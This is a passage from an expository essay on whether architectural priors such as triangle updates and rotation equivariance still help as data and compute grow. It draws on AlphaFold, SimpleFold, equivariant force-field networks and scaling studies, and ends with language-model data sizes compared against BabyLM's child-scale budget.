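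The network also kept a table with an entry for every pair of residues, where each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two are related. The entries have to be consistent with each other to describe a real object. For example, if residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updated the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. If z_ij is the entry for residues i and j, one of these updates, *triangle multiplication*, adds

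Σ_k a(z_ik) × b(z_jk),

where a and b are learned weighted sums and k runs over all residues. *Triangle attention* does a similar job, but also learns how much weight to give each k. This wiring doesn't force the distances to be consistent, but it makes consistency easy to learn. It is also expensive. A chain of 500 residues has 250,000 pairs and 500 possible third corners for each, so a single update involves 125 million combinations.

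After 48 blocks of such updates, a smaller part of the network, the structure module, used the table to give each residue a *frame*, meaning a position and an orientation in space. All the frames started at the same point and moved independently, so the network could correct one part of the protein without moving the rest of the chain.

The structure module used *invariant point attention*, which makes residues that are close in space influence each other more. Each residue i places a query point q_i and a key point k_i in its own frame, and T_i converts them to shared coordinates. The influence of residue j on residue i decreases with the squared distance

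|T_i q_i − T_j k_j|².

If the whole protein turns, both points turn with it and the distance between them stays the same, so the attention is invariant to rotation. The module then moved each frame using that frame's own coordinates, so the predicted structure turned with the protein. Rotation symmetry was therefore exact from the start of training.

Finally, AlphaFold 2 used knowledge of chemistry. A penalty late in training discouraged impossible geometry, such as a broken link between neighbouring residues, and a physics program adjusted the finished prediction to remove any errors that remained. This adjustment did not improve the accuracy scores.

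Jumper and colleagues concluded that these biases let the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data", although they did not measure how many fewer structures it needed as a result. When other researchers retrained the design on smaller sets, some with only 1,000 experimental structures, it still predicted unfamiliar shapes surprisingly well.

### Removing one part at a time

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of the network with a component missing and tested them on the CASP proteins and on 2,261 newer chains that had little similarity to known structures. They found that many components contributed to accuracy. A network with only one of the two triangle updates still produced accurate structures, though using both was better.

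Removing invariant point attention alone, so that the network calculated each residue's position directly from its numbers for that residue, had only a small effect. But removing it together with *recycling*, in which the network's output goes back in as input for another round, did much more damage. Recycling can apparently make up for a weaker structure module, so testing one part at a time can understate what that part contributes. In his essay *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who co-wrote the 2021 review, called the result for invariant point attention especially important for understanding the system.

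The effect was probably small because the pair table already has the symmetry. It describes how residues are related to each other, and the distance between two residues is the same whichever way the protein is facing. The blocks that update the table also work out much of the protein's shape. Jumper and colleagues froze the 48 blocks and trained a separate structure module to predict a structure after each one. For one protein, the final structure appeared within the first few blocks, while a harder protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 needed nearly all of them.

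### The new structure module

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 kept AlphaFold 2's pair table, both triangle updates and the 48 blocks. It reduced the processing of the alignment to four small blocks, which pass on information only through the pair table. The largest change was in the structure module, where it removed frames, invariant point attention and the chemical penalties.

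AlphaFold 3 replaced these parts with a *diffusion model*, the kind of network that many image generators use. In training, a program takes a known structure, turns and shifts it at random, and adds noise to the coordinates of every atom. The network then predicts the coordinates without the noise. When there is little noise, it learns details such as bond lengths, and when there is a lot, it learns the overall shape. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

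AlphaFold 3's diffusion model receives each atom's coordinates as ordinary numbers. Rotating a protein changes these numbers, and nothing in the architecture makes the model treat the rotated protein as the same one. It has to learn this from randomly rotated training structures, a form of data augmentation. It gets many rotations because the most computationally demanding part of the network runs only once per training example, and the diffusion model then trains on 48 noisy, randomly rotated copies. With 256 examples per step, that makes 12,288 copies.

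Abramson and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. In AlphaFold 2, removing most of the structure module's complexity had "only a modest effect" on accuracy. Frames and side-chain angles suit amino acids, but they are awkward for drug molecules, whose atoms can be arranged in almost any way. The chemical penalties had also needed careful tuning.

A diffusion model also needs such penalties less. If an atom is equally likely to be in either of two places, the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is halfway between them, where the atom may never be and its bonds may be impossible. A diffusion model learns to produce one of the likely positions instead, so the local structure stays sharp even when the atom's position is uncertain. The network also worked without built-in rotation symmetry, so leaving it out simplified the design.

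AlphaFold 3 predicted single chains, pairs of proteins and especially antibodies bound to their targets more accurately than the version of AlphaFold 2 built for protein complexes. For small molecules, it outperformed standard docking programs, even those given information from the solved structure that would not be available in practice. The comparison with AlphaFold 2 does not isolate the effect of removing the rotation symmetry, because the two systems also differed in their data, training and much of their design. But any accuracy lost by removing it was smaller than the gains from the other changes.

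### How plain attention can measure distance

Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, explain how an ordinary transformer can do without a special geometric step. Take points on a line, and give the point x the list (x, −x, 1, −1). Transformers normally rescale each list to a standard size before comparing lists. After that step, the inner product of the lists for x and y is

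4(1 + xy)/√((1 + x²)(1 + y²)) ≈ 4 − 2(x − y)²

when x and y are small. For x = 0.1 and y = 0.3, the exact value is 3.927 and the approximation gives 3.92. Attention turns inner products into shares using an exponential, so the share falls off with distance along a bell curve, and points near each other influence each other most. The same construction works in three dimensions. In simulations, each attention calculation needed only five numbers per point to measure distance well.

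Ellmen and colleagues also tested how much data this takes. They trained a small transformer on 100 artificial structures of five random points each. Without random rotations, it fitted the training structures much better than new ones. When they randomly rotated each structure every time it came up, the errors on training and new structures were almost equal, and the error on new structures was much lower than without rotations. They also trained a transformer to fill in hidden amino acids in about 36,000 real protein chains. Adding coordinates raised its accuracy from about 23 to 38 percent, and attention in the early layers followed a bell curve in distance, as the theory predicts.

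Random rotations can therefore substitute for built-in symmetry even with few examples, at least in a task with only five points. The result may not hold for a protein with thousands of atoms.

### Wrong handedness, overlaps and invented structure

Removing the built-in chemistry led to new errors. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images, and living things usually use only one. Both forms have the same distances between atoms, so a network can get every distance right and still produce the wrong form. AlphaFold 2's main protection against this was its training objective, which compared atom positions within each residue's frame of reference. On a test with small molecules, AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong handedness in 4.4 percent of cases, even though it received a correct reference structure for each molecule as input.

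It also sometimes placed atoms on top of each other, and in extreme cases whole copies of a chain overlapped. A third problem was *hallucination*. AlphaFold 3 tended to generate a plausible compact structure for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, though it usually marked these regions as very uncertain.

Abramson and colleagues dealt with the first two problems mostly after the prediction. The program normally generates 25 candidate structures and ranks them. On the small-molecule test, a candidate with the wrong handedness or with a molecule overlapping the protein had its score divided by 100. The 4.4 percent rate of handedness errors remained after this ranking. Penalties also reduced overlaps, but some remained, almost all in very large complexes of protein with DNA or RNA.

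AlphaFold 3's developers used training data to reduce hallucination, in which the model predicts structure for regions that have none. AlphaFold 2 draws such regions as long, loose ribbons, so the developers added structures predicted by its version for complexes to AlphaFold 3's training set. The new model learned to draw ribbons too, and hallucinated much less often.

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) presents an open model built on AlphaFold 3's published design. It handles the chemistry more directly, using a method called Boltz-steering that pushes the structure towards physically possible arrangements while the model removes noise. This fixed almost all of the handedness errors and overlaps without reducing accuracy. The method applies expert knowledge as rules during prediction, without changing the network's weights.

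Wohlwend and colleagues also found a weakness caused by leaving out rotation symmetry. AlphaFold 3's training rotates each prediction to match the correct structure before measuring the error, so a prediction in the wrong orientation is not penalised. In theory, a network could memorise every training structure in one fixed orientation and get a perfect score. It would then fail when generating structures, because each step blends the current noisy structure with the prediction, and blending two copies in different orientations distorts the result. They addressed this by aligning the two before each blend. Aligning them helped more when the network was trained on only part of the data, where memorising is more likely, and made little difference to the final model. This is some evidence that rotation symmetry matters more when data are scarce.

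### Leaving out the triangles

AlphaFold 3 removed the part of AlphaFold 2 whose removal had reduced accuracy the least. In *SimpleFold* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple dropped the alignments, the pair table and the triangle updates as well as the rotation symmetry. Their network consists of standard transformer layers and trains on randomly rotated structures with a method closely related to diffusion.

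SimpleFold replaces the alignment with the output of ESM2, a transformer-based protein language model that others had trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a large collection of sequences. ESM2's output gives SimpleFold a learned prior about which sequences evolution produces. SimpleFold also has some built-in knowledge. Its training objective includes a term for the distances between nearby atoms, and it receives a rule-based reference shape for each amino acid.

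Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with earlier programs on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 test and 70 harder ones from CASP. The table gives the average TM-score, which measures how closely the predicted overall shape matches the true one (1 is a perfect match). ESMFold, an earlier program from Meta, also uses a protein language model but keeps the pair table and triangles.

| Program | Source of evolutionary information | Pair table and triangles | CAMEO22 | CASP |
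|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | alignment | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | language model | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | language model | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | language model | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The large SimpleFold scored slightly below ESMFold on the easier test and slightly above it on the harder one, so with enough training it could do without triangle updates. The Oxford blog post *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* describes it as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. That fits the CAMEO22 scores but understates the gap of 0.125 on CASP. Most of this gap probably comes from AlphaFold 2's use of alignments, because ESMFold has triangle updates and is about as far behind. Wang and colleagues suggest other causes, including AlphaFold 2's ability to use known structures of related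 proteins as templates.

Other researchers have found that triangles still matter, especially where two molecules meet. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) removed triangle attention and some other parts from Boltz-1 but kept triangle multiplication. The resulting network, Pairmixer, matched Boltz-1's accuracy with 34 percent less training time and was up to four times faster on long sequences.

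Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues also trained a transformer with no updates to the pair table in its main blocks. It placed antibodies acceptably against their targets in 8 percent of cases, while Pairmixer and the original both managed 23 percent. Pairmixer also scored better than the plain transformer on distances between residues in 93.7 percent of the test structures. The exception was RNA, where the plain transformer scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Pairmixer 0.59. The researchers think this is because there are few RNA structures to train on. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which built-in structure helps most when data are scarce, but a difference of 0.02 on 27 structures is too small to conclude much from.

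In *Triangles Are All You Need*, Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the triangle updates but reduce the computation they require. Their operation, TriHyena, also combines information over a third residue k, but it weights each k by a learned filter that depends only on how far k is from j along the chain. This is a convolution, which a standard algorithm computes quickly, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the chain's length rather than with its cube, as in the older updates. But TriHyena never uses the table entry for the pair (j, k), the third side of the triangle.

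The researchers trained three small-scale versions of RosettaFold-3, a program similar to AlphaFold 3. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how closely the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the true ones.

| Version | Single proteins | Where two proteins meet | Where a protein meets a small molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original triangle updates | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena in place of triangle attention | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
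| TriHyena in place of both | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

Triangle attention was again easy to replace, but replacing both updates lowered the score by about 0.04 where molecules meet. The drop may occur because a filter based on distance along the chain makes little sense between two separate chains. Moradzadeh and colleagues point out that they trained on pieces of 256 residues or atoms and tested on structures of up to 1,100, so the cause could be the difference in length instead.

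The results from SimpleFold and Pairmixer's plain transformer seem to conflict, but two differences between the tests could explain this. SimpleFold predicts single chains, while leaving out triangle operations most clearly reduces accuracy on interactions between molecules. The training sets also differ greatly in size.

### Structures predicted by earlier models

SimpleFold trained on about 160,000 experimental structures. Its largest version also trained on roughly 8.9 million predicted structures, so experiments supplied less than 2 percent of its data. The predicted structures came from public databases of predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both use pair tables and triangle operations. When Wang and colleagues trained a mid-sized SimpleFold on four increasingly large sets, from the experimental structures alone to the full collection, its accuracy tended to rise with each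 addition.

AlphaFold 2 had already trained partly on predictions. A first network trained on experimental structures, then predicted structures for 355,993 sequences that had none. A second network, with the same design and therefore the same built-in structure, took 75 percent of its training examples from these predictions and was considerably more accurate. The gain came from the extra sequences and from giving the second network only part of each alignment, which made its task harder.

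SimpleFold learned from models with built-in knowledge that it lacks, which makes it more like the vision transformer that Touvron and colleagues trained to copy a convolutional network. AlphaFold 2 used an alignment to work out each structure, and SimpleFold then learned to predict the same structure from the sequence and the language model's output. The evolutionary and geometric knowledge that Apple's researchers removed from the architecture could therefore return through the training coordinates. AlphaFold 3 is a small, clear example of this effect. AlphaFold 2 draws regions without a fixed shape as ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 does the same because its developers included those ribbons in its training data.

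Wang and colleagues kept only predictions that the earlier programs rated as high-confidence, so the student model trained mostly on proteins that were easy for those programs to predict. It also had no way to detect errors in the high-confidence predictions. They partly corrected for this by finishing training on a smaller set in which about 37 percent of the structures were experimental.

The evidence suggests that AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold made up for their simpler designs in different ways. AlphaFold 3 gave up exact rotation symmetry, which was easy to make up for because its pair table does not depend on orientation and rotating training examples takes almost no computation. SimpleFold also gave up the pair table and the triangle updates, and compensated with a language model and millions of predicted structures. Those structures exist because AlphaFold 2 could learn from about 100,000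 measured ones.

A fair test would train networks with and without triangles on experimental structures alone. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues came closest, with a training set that included only about 270,000 predicted structures, and their plain transformer did worse on nearly every task. None of these studies removed rotation symmetry alone while increasing the data, but researchers have done so in models that predict the forces between atoms.

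## Molecular forces and colliding objects: does built-in rotation symmetry still pay at scale?

To simulate a molecule, a computer moves its atoms in tiny time steps, and at each step it needs the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are too slow for long simulations or large numbers of atoms, so researchers run them on a limited set of structures and train a network to reproduce the results. Because each training example takes a lot of computation, expert knowledge that reduces the amount of data needed is valuable. One exact piece of such knowledge is that the laws governing atoms have no preferred direction in space.

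The network receives a chemical element and three coordinates for each atom. It predicts the energy V of the whole structure, which is one number, and a force for each atom, which is an arrow with three components. The force on atom j is

f_j = −∂V/∂r_j,

where r_j is the atom's position, so the arrow points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. If someone turns the molecule, the energy stays the same and every arrow turns with the molecule. A bond that pulled an atom to the right now pulls it upwards, for example. A network without this property would make a molecule behave differently depending on which way it faced.

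### One weight or four

A two-dimensional example shows how a layer can guarantee this. Suppose an atom sits at the origin and a neighbour at (2, 0) pulls it with a force of (1, 0). A plain linear layer computes the force from the neighbour's position (x, y) as

F_x = ax + by and F_y = cx + dy.

Training on this example moves a to 0.5 and c to 0. The weights b and d multiply y, which is zero here, so they keep their random starting values, say 0.3 and −0.2. After a quarter turn the neighbour is at (0, 2) and the correct force is (0, 1), but the layer predicts (0.6, −0.4). The fully connected network in the task with 1,000 coordinates failed on unseen coordinates for the same reason. The plain layer needs an example in another orientation to learn that b should be 0 and d should be 0.5.

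An equivariant layer instead multiplies the arrow to the neighbour by a number φ that depends only on the arrow's length. The same training example sets φ to 0.5 at length 2. Rotating the arrow a quarter turn doesn't change its length, so the layer predicts (0, 1) without further training.

This also works with several neighbours. Add one at (0, 1) that pushes the atom away, with φ equal to −3 at distance 1. The total force is 0.5 × (2, 0) − 3 × (0, 1) = (1, −3). After a quarter turn the neighbours are at (0, 2) and (−1, 0), and the layer gives (3, 1), which is exactly (1, −3) after a quarter turn. For any rotation R,

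Σ φ(|Rr|) Rr = R Σ φ(|r|) r,

because rotations preserve lengths. The equality holds whatever φ is, so φ can be a neural network, and the guarantee applies even to the random weights before training.

A network can also respect rotations by using only distances, but its layers then pass on less information. An atom with neighbours at distances 1 and 2 receives the same two numbers whether the neighbours are on the same side or on opposite sides. More elaborate designs pass on arrows, which are *tensors* of order 1 (plain numbers have order 0), or tensors of higher order, which describe finer patterns of directions.

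### NequIP and the thousandfold saving

In 2022 these designs seemed to save a great deal of data. Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022) presented NequIP, a network that passes tensors between neighbouring atoms, in *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials*. They trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network that other researchers had trained on 133,500 such structures. When NequIP's training objective was weighted mostly toward forces, its force errors were between 9.5 and 11.7 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 25.4 to 43.3 for DeepMD.

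The saving did not extend to energies, where NequIP's errors were 1.7 to 16 times DeepMD's. When Batzner and colleagues gave energies more weight, NequIP's energy errors fell, but its force errors rose to about DeepMD's level. Part of the reason is that a structure with N atoms provides 3N force components but only one energy. A structure of 100 atoms gives 300 force values, so 133 structures provide many more than 133 training values.

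The two programs also differed in many ways besides their use of symmetry. For a closer comparison, Batzner and colleagues limited NequIP to tensors of order 0, so that it used only distances. On 1,000 structures of aspirin, its force error was 42.2 meV/Å with order 0, 12.6 with vectors and 8.2 with tensors up to order 3. On liquid water, with 10 to 1,000 training structures, the versions with vectors or higher tensors had lower errors at every size, and their errors also fell more steeply as the training set grew. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work had suggested that a better method lowers the error curve without changing its slope.

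This experiment measures the value of directional information, because the order-0 network also respects rotations exactly. The same is true of a comparison by Stark and colleagues, described in the review *Machine learning and data-driven methods in computational surface and interface science*. For hydrogen on copper surfaces, a network that used directions as well as distances needed fewer training points than one that used only distances. Neither result shows how a network without built-in rotation symmetry would perform, or what happens with millions of examples.

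### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, tested both questions on a task whose data is easy to generate. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects move under gravity and collide. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles, with an average of 5,470 triangles per scene. The network takes the meshes at two successive moments and predicts the position of every corner at the next moment. Collisions make this hard because they seldom happen at a corner and the forces change almost instantly. The rotation symmetry is exact as long as the direction of gravity rotates with the scene.

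One network was a standard transformer that took each triangle as one token, or unit of input. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has the same overall design but stores geometric information in lists of 16 numbers that represent points, planes and movements. If its input is rotated, shifted or reflected, its output changes in the same way. Both networks also had other knowledge built in. Half of their attention calculations could relate only triangles of the same object, both had to move each object as a rigid body, and neither depended on the order of the triangles.

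In the first experiment, data were practically unlimited, and each network trained with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. For each budget, Brehmer and colleagues tried several ways of dividing it between more weights and more training. They fitted the error on test scenes with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Choosing the best division for a budget of C operations gives an error of 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

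By these formulas, the standard transformer's error was 2.3 times the equivariant transformer's at 10^16 operations and 1.8 times at 10^19. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the data fit a constant ratio of about two. Halving the standard transformer's error takes about 13 times as many operations, so the built-in symmetry saved a lot of computing even with plenty of data.

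The second experiment fixed the budget at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion, or from roughly 370 examples to 37 million. With the smallest set, each network went through the data about 600,000 times. The standard transformer fell further behind the equivariant one as the training set shrank. When the networks made thousands of passes through the data, augmenting it with random rotations, shifts and reflections let the standard transformer match the equivariant one. With a single pass, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead.

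The equivariant network needs fewer operations, but it may not train faster. It performs about ten times as many operations per weight, in small steps that use graphics processors poorly. Two networks trained with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, which might cancel most of the 13-fold reduction in operations. Brehmer and colleagues expect better software to narrow this difference. They also warn that their largest training runs used far fewer than the roughly 10^25 operations used to train the largest language models of the time.

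The best way to use extra computing also differed between the two networks. With ten times as much computing, the standard transformer should have about twice as many weights and five times as much training, while the equivariant one should have nearly five times as many weights and twice as much training. This may be because the equivariant network can represent free flight with very few weights but needs many more to model collisions accurately.

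### Four networks on 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the gap between networks with and without built-in rotation symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks to predict energies and forces for 34 million neutral molecular structures, about 920 million atoms in total, and used each structure once. The data came from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large public collection of quantum-mechanical calculations.

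All four are *message-passing* networks, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from the atoms within a fixed distance. They differ in the geometric information they use. The table gives the exponents without their minus signs, so a larger number means the error falls faster. The last column gives the factor by which the error shrinks when the number of operations increases tenfold.

| Network | Geometric information | Largest size (million weights) | Exponent for data | Exponent for weights | Exponent for operations | Gain from ten times the operations |
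|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | raw arrows, no rotation symmetry | 79 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| EGNN | distances, with arrows that turn correctly | 63 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 8.3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| eSEN | tensors of order 2 and above | 3.7 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

By the fitted formulas, the plain network's error was 2.4 times eSEN's at 10^16 operations and 4.4 times at 10^17. Although eSEN performs fewer operations per second, the networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared them by training time on identical processors. The gap between the plain network and eSEN also persisted on a more varied set of about 4 million structures, including metal complexes, electrolytes and biological molecules.

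The growing gap is hard to explain by the number of dimensions that rotation symmetry removes. Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved that continuous symmetries steepen learning curves by removing dimensions, but an average molecule here has 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotations account for only three. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out this mismatch and leave the explanation open.

The table suggests that symmetry only partly explains the exponents. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations exactly, yet their exponents differ much more from one another than EGNN's does from the plain network's. Raising the highest tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent. As with NequIP, the ability to describe directions in detail seems to matter at least as much as symmetry. An equivariant design can pass on such detail without breaking the symmetry, so the two benefits tend to occur together.

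### A penalty in place of wiring

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested whether a penalty in the plain network's training objective could replace built-in symmetry. The penalty was the network's average error on five randomly rotated copies of each training structure, measured against the correctly rotated forces.

The penalty made the error fall slightly faster with more data but more slowly with more weights. The exponent for operations stayed at about 0.14, so the penalty did not give the plain network the steeper curve of the equivariant ones. Reaching the same error also took about six times as many operations, because the network had to process six structures instead of one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one simple penalty, so a better one, or one that needs less compute, could still help.

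Averaging predictions over rotations after training didn't change the slope either. It reduced the plain network's error slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rotations.

They also tested augmentation by training on 1 percent of the structures for 100 passes. The plain network eventually overfitted without random rotations, but with them it followed the same curve as on fresh data, so augmentation worked as well as new molecules. That curve was still shallow, though, and eSEN's lead kept growing.

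### Why the two studies disagree

| | Brehmer and colleagues | Ngo and Ravanbakhsh |
|---|---|---|
| Task | next positions of colliding objects | energies and forces of molecules |
| Networks | two transformers of similar design | four message-passing networks |
| Operations | 10^16 to 10^19 | up to about 4 × 10^17 for the plain network |
| Exponent for operations, plain | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Exponent for operations, equivariant | 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.40 |
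| Training time | no fitted curve | same ranking as for operations |

The amount of computing is probably not the cause, because the gap between the molecular networks was already growing at budgets where the gap between the two transformers was constant.

The choice of networks is a more likely explanation. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers that differed in little besides the symmetry. The molecular networks also differed in depth and in how they used angles, and GemNet-OC drew information from a radius of 10 ångströms instead of 6. The plain network and EGNN, the simplest equivariant design, have exponents of 0.14 and 0.17, much closer to the result for colliding objects. The large differences appear only with networks that use more detailed geometric information.

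The plain molecular network may also have been a weak baseline. It did worse when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made it deeper, a known problem with message passing, so they kept it at five layers and only widened it. The early comparisons between vision transformers and ResNets had a similar weakness. An ordinary transformer did even worse on the molecular task, and its error stopped falling soon after training began. Others have since trained one successfully.

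The tasks probably matter too. The force on an atom depends on the exact arrangement of its neighbours in all directions, which high-order tensors describe well. Colliding objects spend much of their time in free flight, and the hard part is finding where two surfaces meet, so directional detail may help less there.

The two studies also disagree about augmentation, perhaps partly because they trained for different numbers of passes over the data. The standard transformer caught up with the equivariant model after thousands of passes over a small dataset, while the molecular networks made only 100 passes. Neither study tested both training lengths on both tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

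### Plain networks on current benchmarks

Several strong force models are not equivariant, which suggests that the gap does not keep growing. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) describes PET, a network with 730 million weights and no built-in rotation symmetry. On Matbench Discovery, which tests how well a model finds stable materials among many candidates, PET scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN (1 is perfect). PET predicted how crystals conduct heat more accurately than eSEN, with an error of 0.119 against 0.170.

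On SPICE, a collection of small molecules and protein fragments, a smaller PET with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test and lower force errors on five. Bigi and colleagues trained it for three times as many passes as eSEN. They expected it to need more training because it has to learn the symmetry from examples, but each pass takes less computing. Based on the speed of the finished models, they estimate that training the two took about the same total computing.

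PET has other symmetries built in. Its predictions don't change when the whole structure moves or when someone lists the atoms in a different order. Bigi and colleagues explain the choice by estimating how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. Their estimate assumes that the copies must be about 0.1 ångströms apart, the distance over which forces change noticeably:

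- For rotations, an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can be anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 20,000 copies.
- For shifts, a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide needs about a million copies, and a molecule in open space needs infinitely many.
- For the order of the atoms, 30 neighbours have 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders.

Rotation is therefore the only one of the three that a network can realistically learn, particularly because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms facing different ways. AlphaFold 3 also learns rotations through data augmentation.

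In a perfectly symmetrical crystal the forces on every atom cancel, so an equivariant network predicts exactly zero force and the atoms stay in place in a simulation, even if the crystal is unstable. PET is only approximately symmetric, so the forces it predicts are slightly uneven and don't cancel exactly. When Bigi and colleagues used it to relax an unstable form of titanium, the crystal changed into a more stable form. This can help someone looking for stable materials but mislead someone studying the original crystal. Researchers can prevent it by removing the part of the forces that breaks the crystal's symmetry.

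Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed even more built-in structure. They gave an ordinary transformer the raw coordinates of the atoms, with no rotation symmetry and no rule about which atoms are neighbours. With a billion weights, its accuracy on energies and forces in OMol25 was competitive with eSEN's for the same data and training budget.

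The transformer also learned some of the structure that designers usually build in. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electric forces do, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range designers normally choose as the limit for neighbours. In later layers it fell more slowly, roughly as 1/distance.

This kind of network failed to learn in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments. The training procedure may explain the difference. Kreiman and colleagues first trained the transformer to predict which range a value falls in, then to predict its exact value.

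Equivariant networks have improved as well. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) describes transformers that respect a small set of rotations, such as the 12 that leave a tetrahedron looking the same. After 80 passes each through OMol25, the tetrahedron version had a force error of 9.33, against 12.64 for a small version of eSEN, and processed data 2.6 times as fast. On simulated protein movements, its squared force errors were 15 percent lower for the protein's backbone and 9 percent lower for all atoms than those of the same transformer without the symmetry. This weakens the argument that built-in symmetry is too slow, since a transformer can have it without the slow tensor arithmetic.

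The benchmarks rank finished systems that differ in size, data and training, so they don't isolate the effect of symmetry. The controlled experiments isolate it better, and they favour built-in symmetry at every budget tested. The two kinds of evidence are compatible because a plain network can make up for the missing symmetry with more weights and more passes, if the available hardware runs them efficiently enough. The prediction that the plain network's disadvantage must keep growing remains doubtful.

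### Small datasets and symmetry already in the data

Built-in symmetry should help most when data are scarce, but even this is not certain. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) allows an unusually clean comparison between built-in symmetry and data augmentation. Its network gives each atom its own set of axes, which turn with the molecule, and describes the atom's surroundings in those axes. Replacing them with one random set of axes for the whole molecule turns the same network into a plain one with rotation augmentation.

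Both versions were trained on varying shares of QM9, a standard collection of small molecules. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but with little data the augmented version sometimes had the lower error. The proof by Bietti, Venturi and Bruna explains why equivariance might help only slightly with few examples, but not why it would hurt. Perhaps the equivariant network needs some data to learn good axes, or the random rotations reduce overfitting in a way that exact symmetry doesn't.

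*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that the average prediction of many networks is exactly equivariant at every moment of training if the networks start from symmetric random weights, train on randomly rotated data, and have an architecture that doesn't favour particular directions. A single network has no such guarantee, so anyone who wants exact equivariance from augmentation has to train and run many.

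Networks can learn rotation symmetry from some data without augmentation. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, trained convolutional networks to fill in fine detail in coarse pictures of turbulent flow between two walls. They rotated the input, rotated the network's answer back, and measured how far it differed from the answer for the original input. This error shrank as the training set grew, even though none of the training examples had been rotated. The error shrank faster for flow in the middle of the channel, where eddies point in many directions, than near a wall, where they line up.

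Augmenting the training data with deliberate rotations reduced the error further. A network with the 24 rotations of a cube built in had the lowest error, or tied for it, in every test, and it had about 250,000 weights instead of 1.8 million. Its lead over the augmented network was small, between 0 and about 6 percent. McConkey and colleagues write that the lead grew on unfamiliar flows, but the errors in their table don't show a clear increase. Both networks took about the same time to train. For researchers with only a few thousand snapshots of one flow, McConkey and colleagues recommend building the symmetry in, or using augmentation if changing the network is too much work.

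## Language: learning from a child's share of words

A designer can write rotation symmetry into a network because it is an exact fact about atoms. Nobody has found an equally exact rule for language, and companies that build language models have mostly relied on adding more text, using far more than children need to learn to speak.

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small datasets, count up to 100 million words as a human-sized amount (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). They chose the figure in 2023 from estimates that a child hears two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million over twelve years, which they rounded up.

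Language models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of training text for several recent open models, from 4 trillion tokens for Google's Gemma 3 4B to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reference model that split a billion words into about 1.6 billion tokens. At that rate, a child's share of 100 million words is about 160 million tokens, and the two models were trained on roughly 25,000 and 225,000 times as much. A child who heard seven million words a year would need more than three million years to hear as many words as Qwen3.5 2B was trained on.

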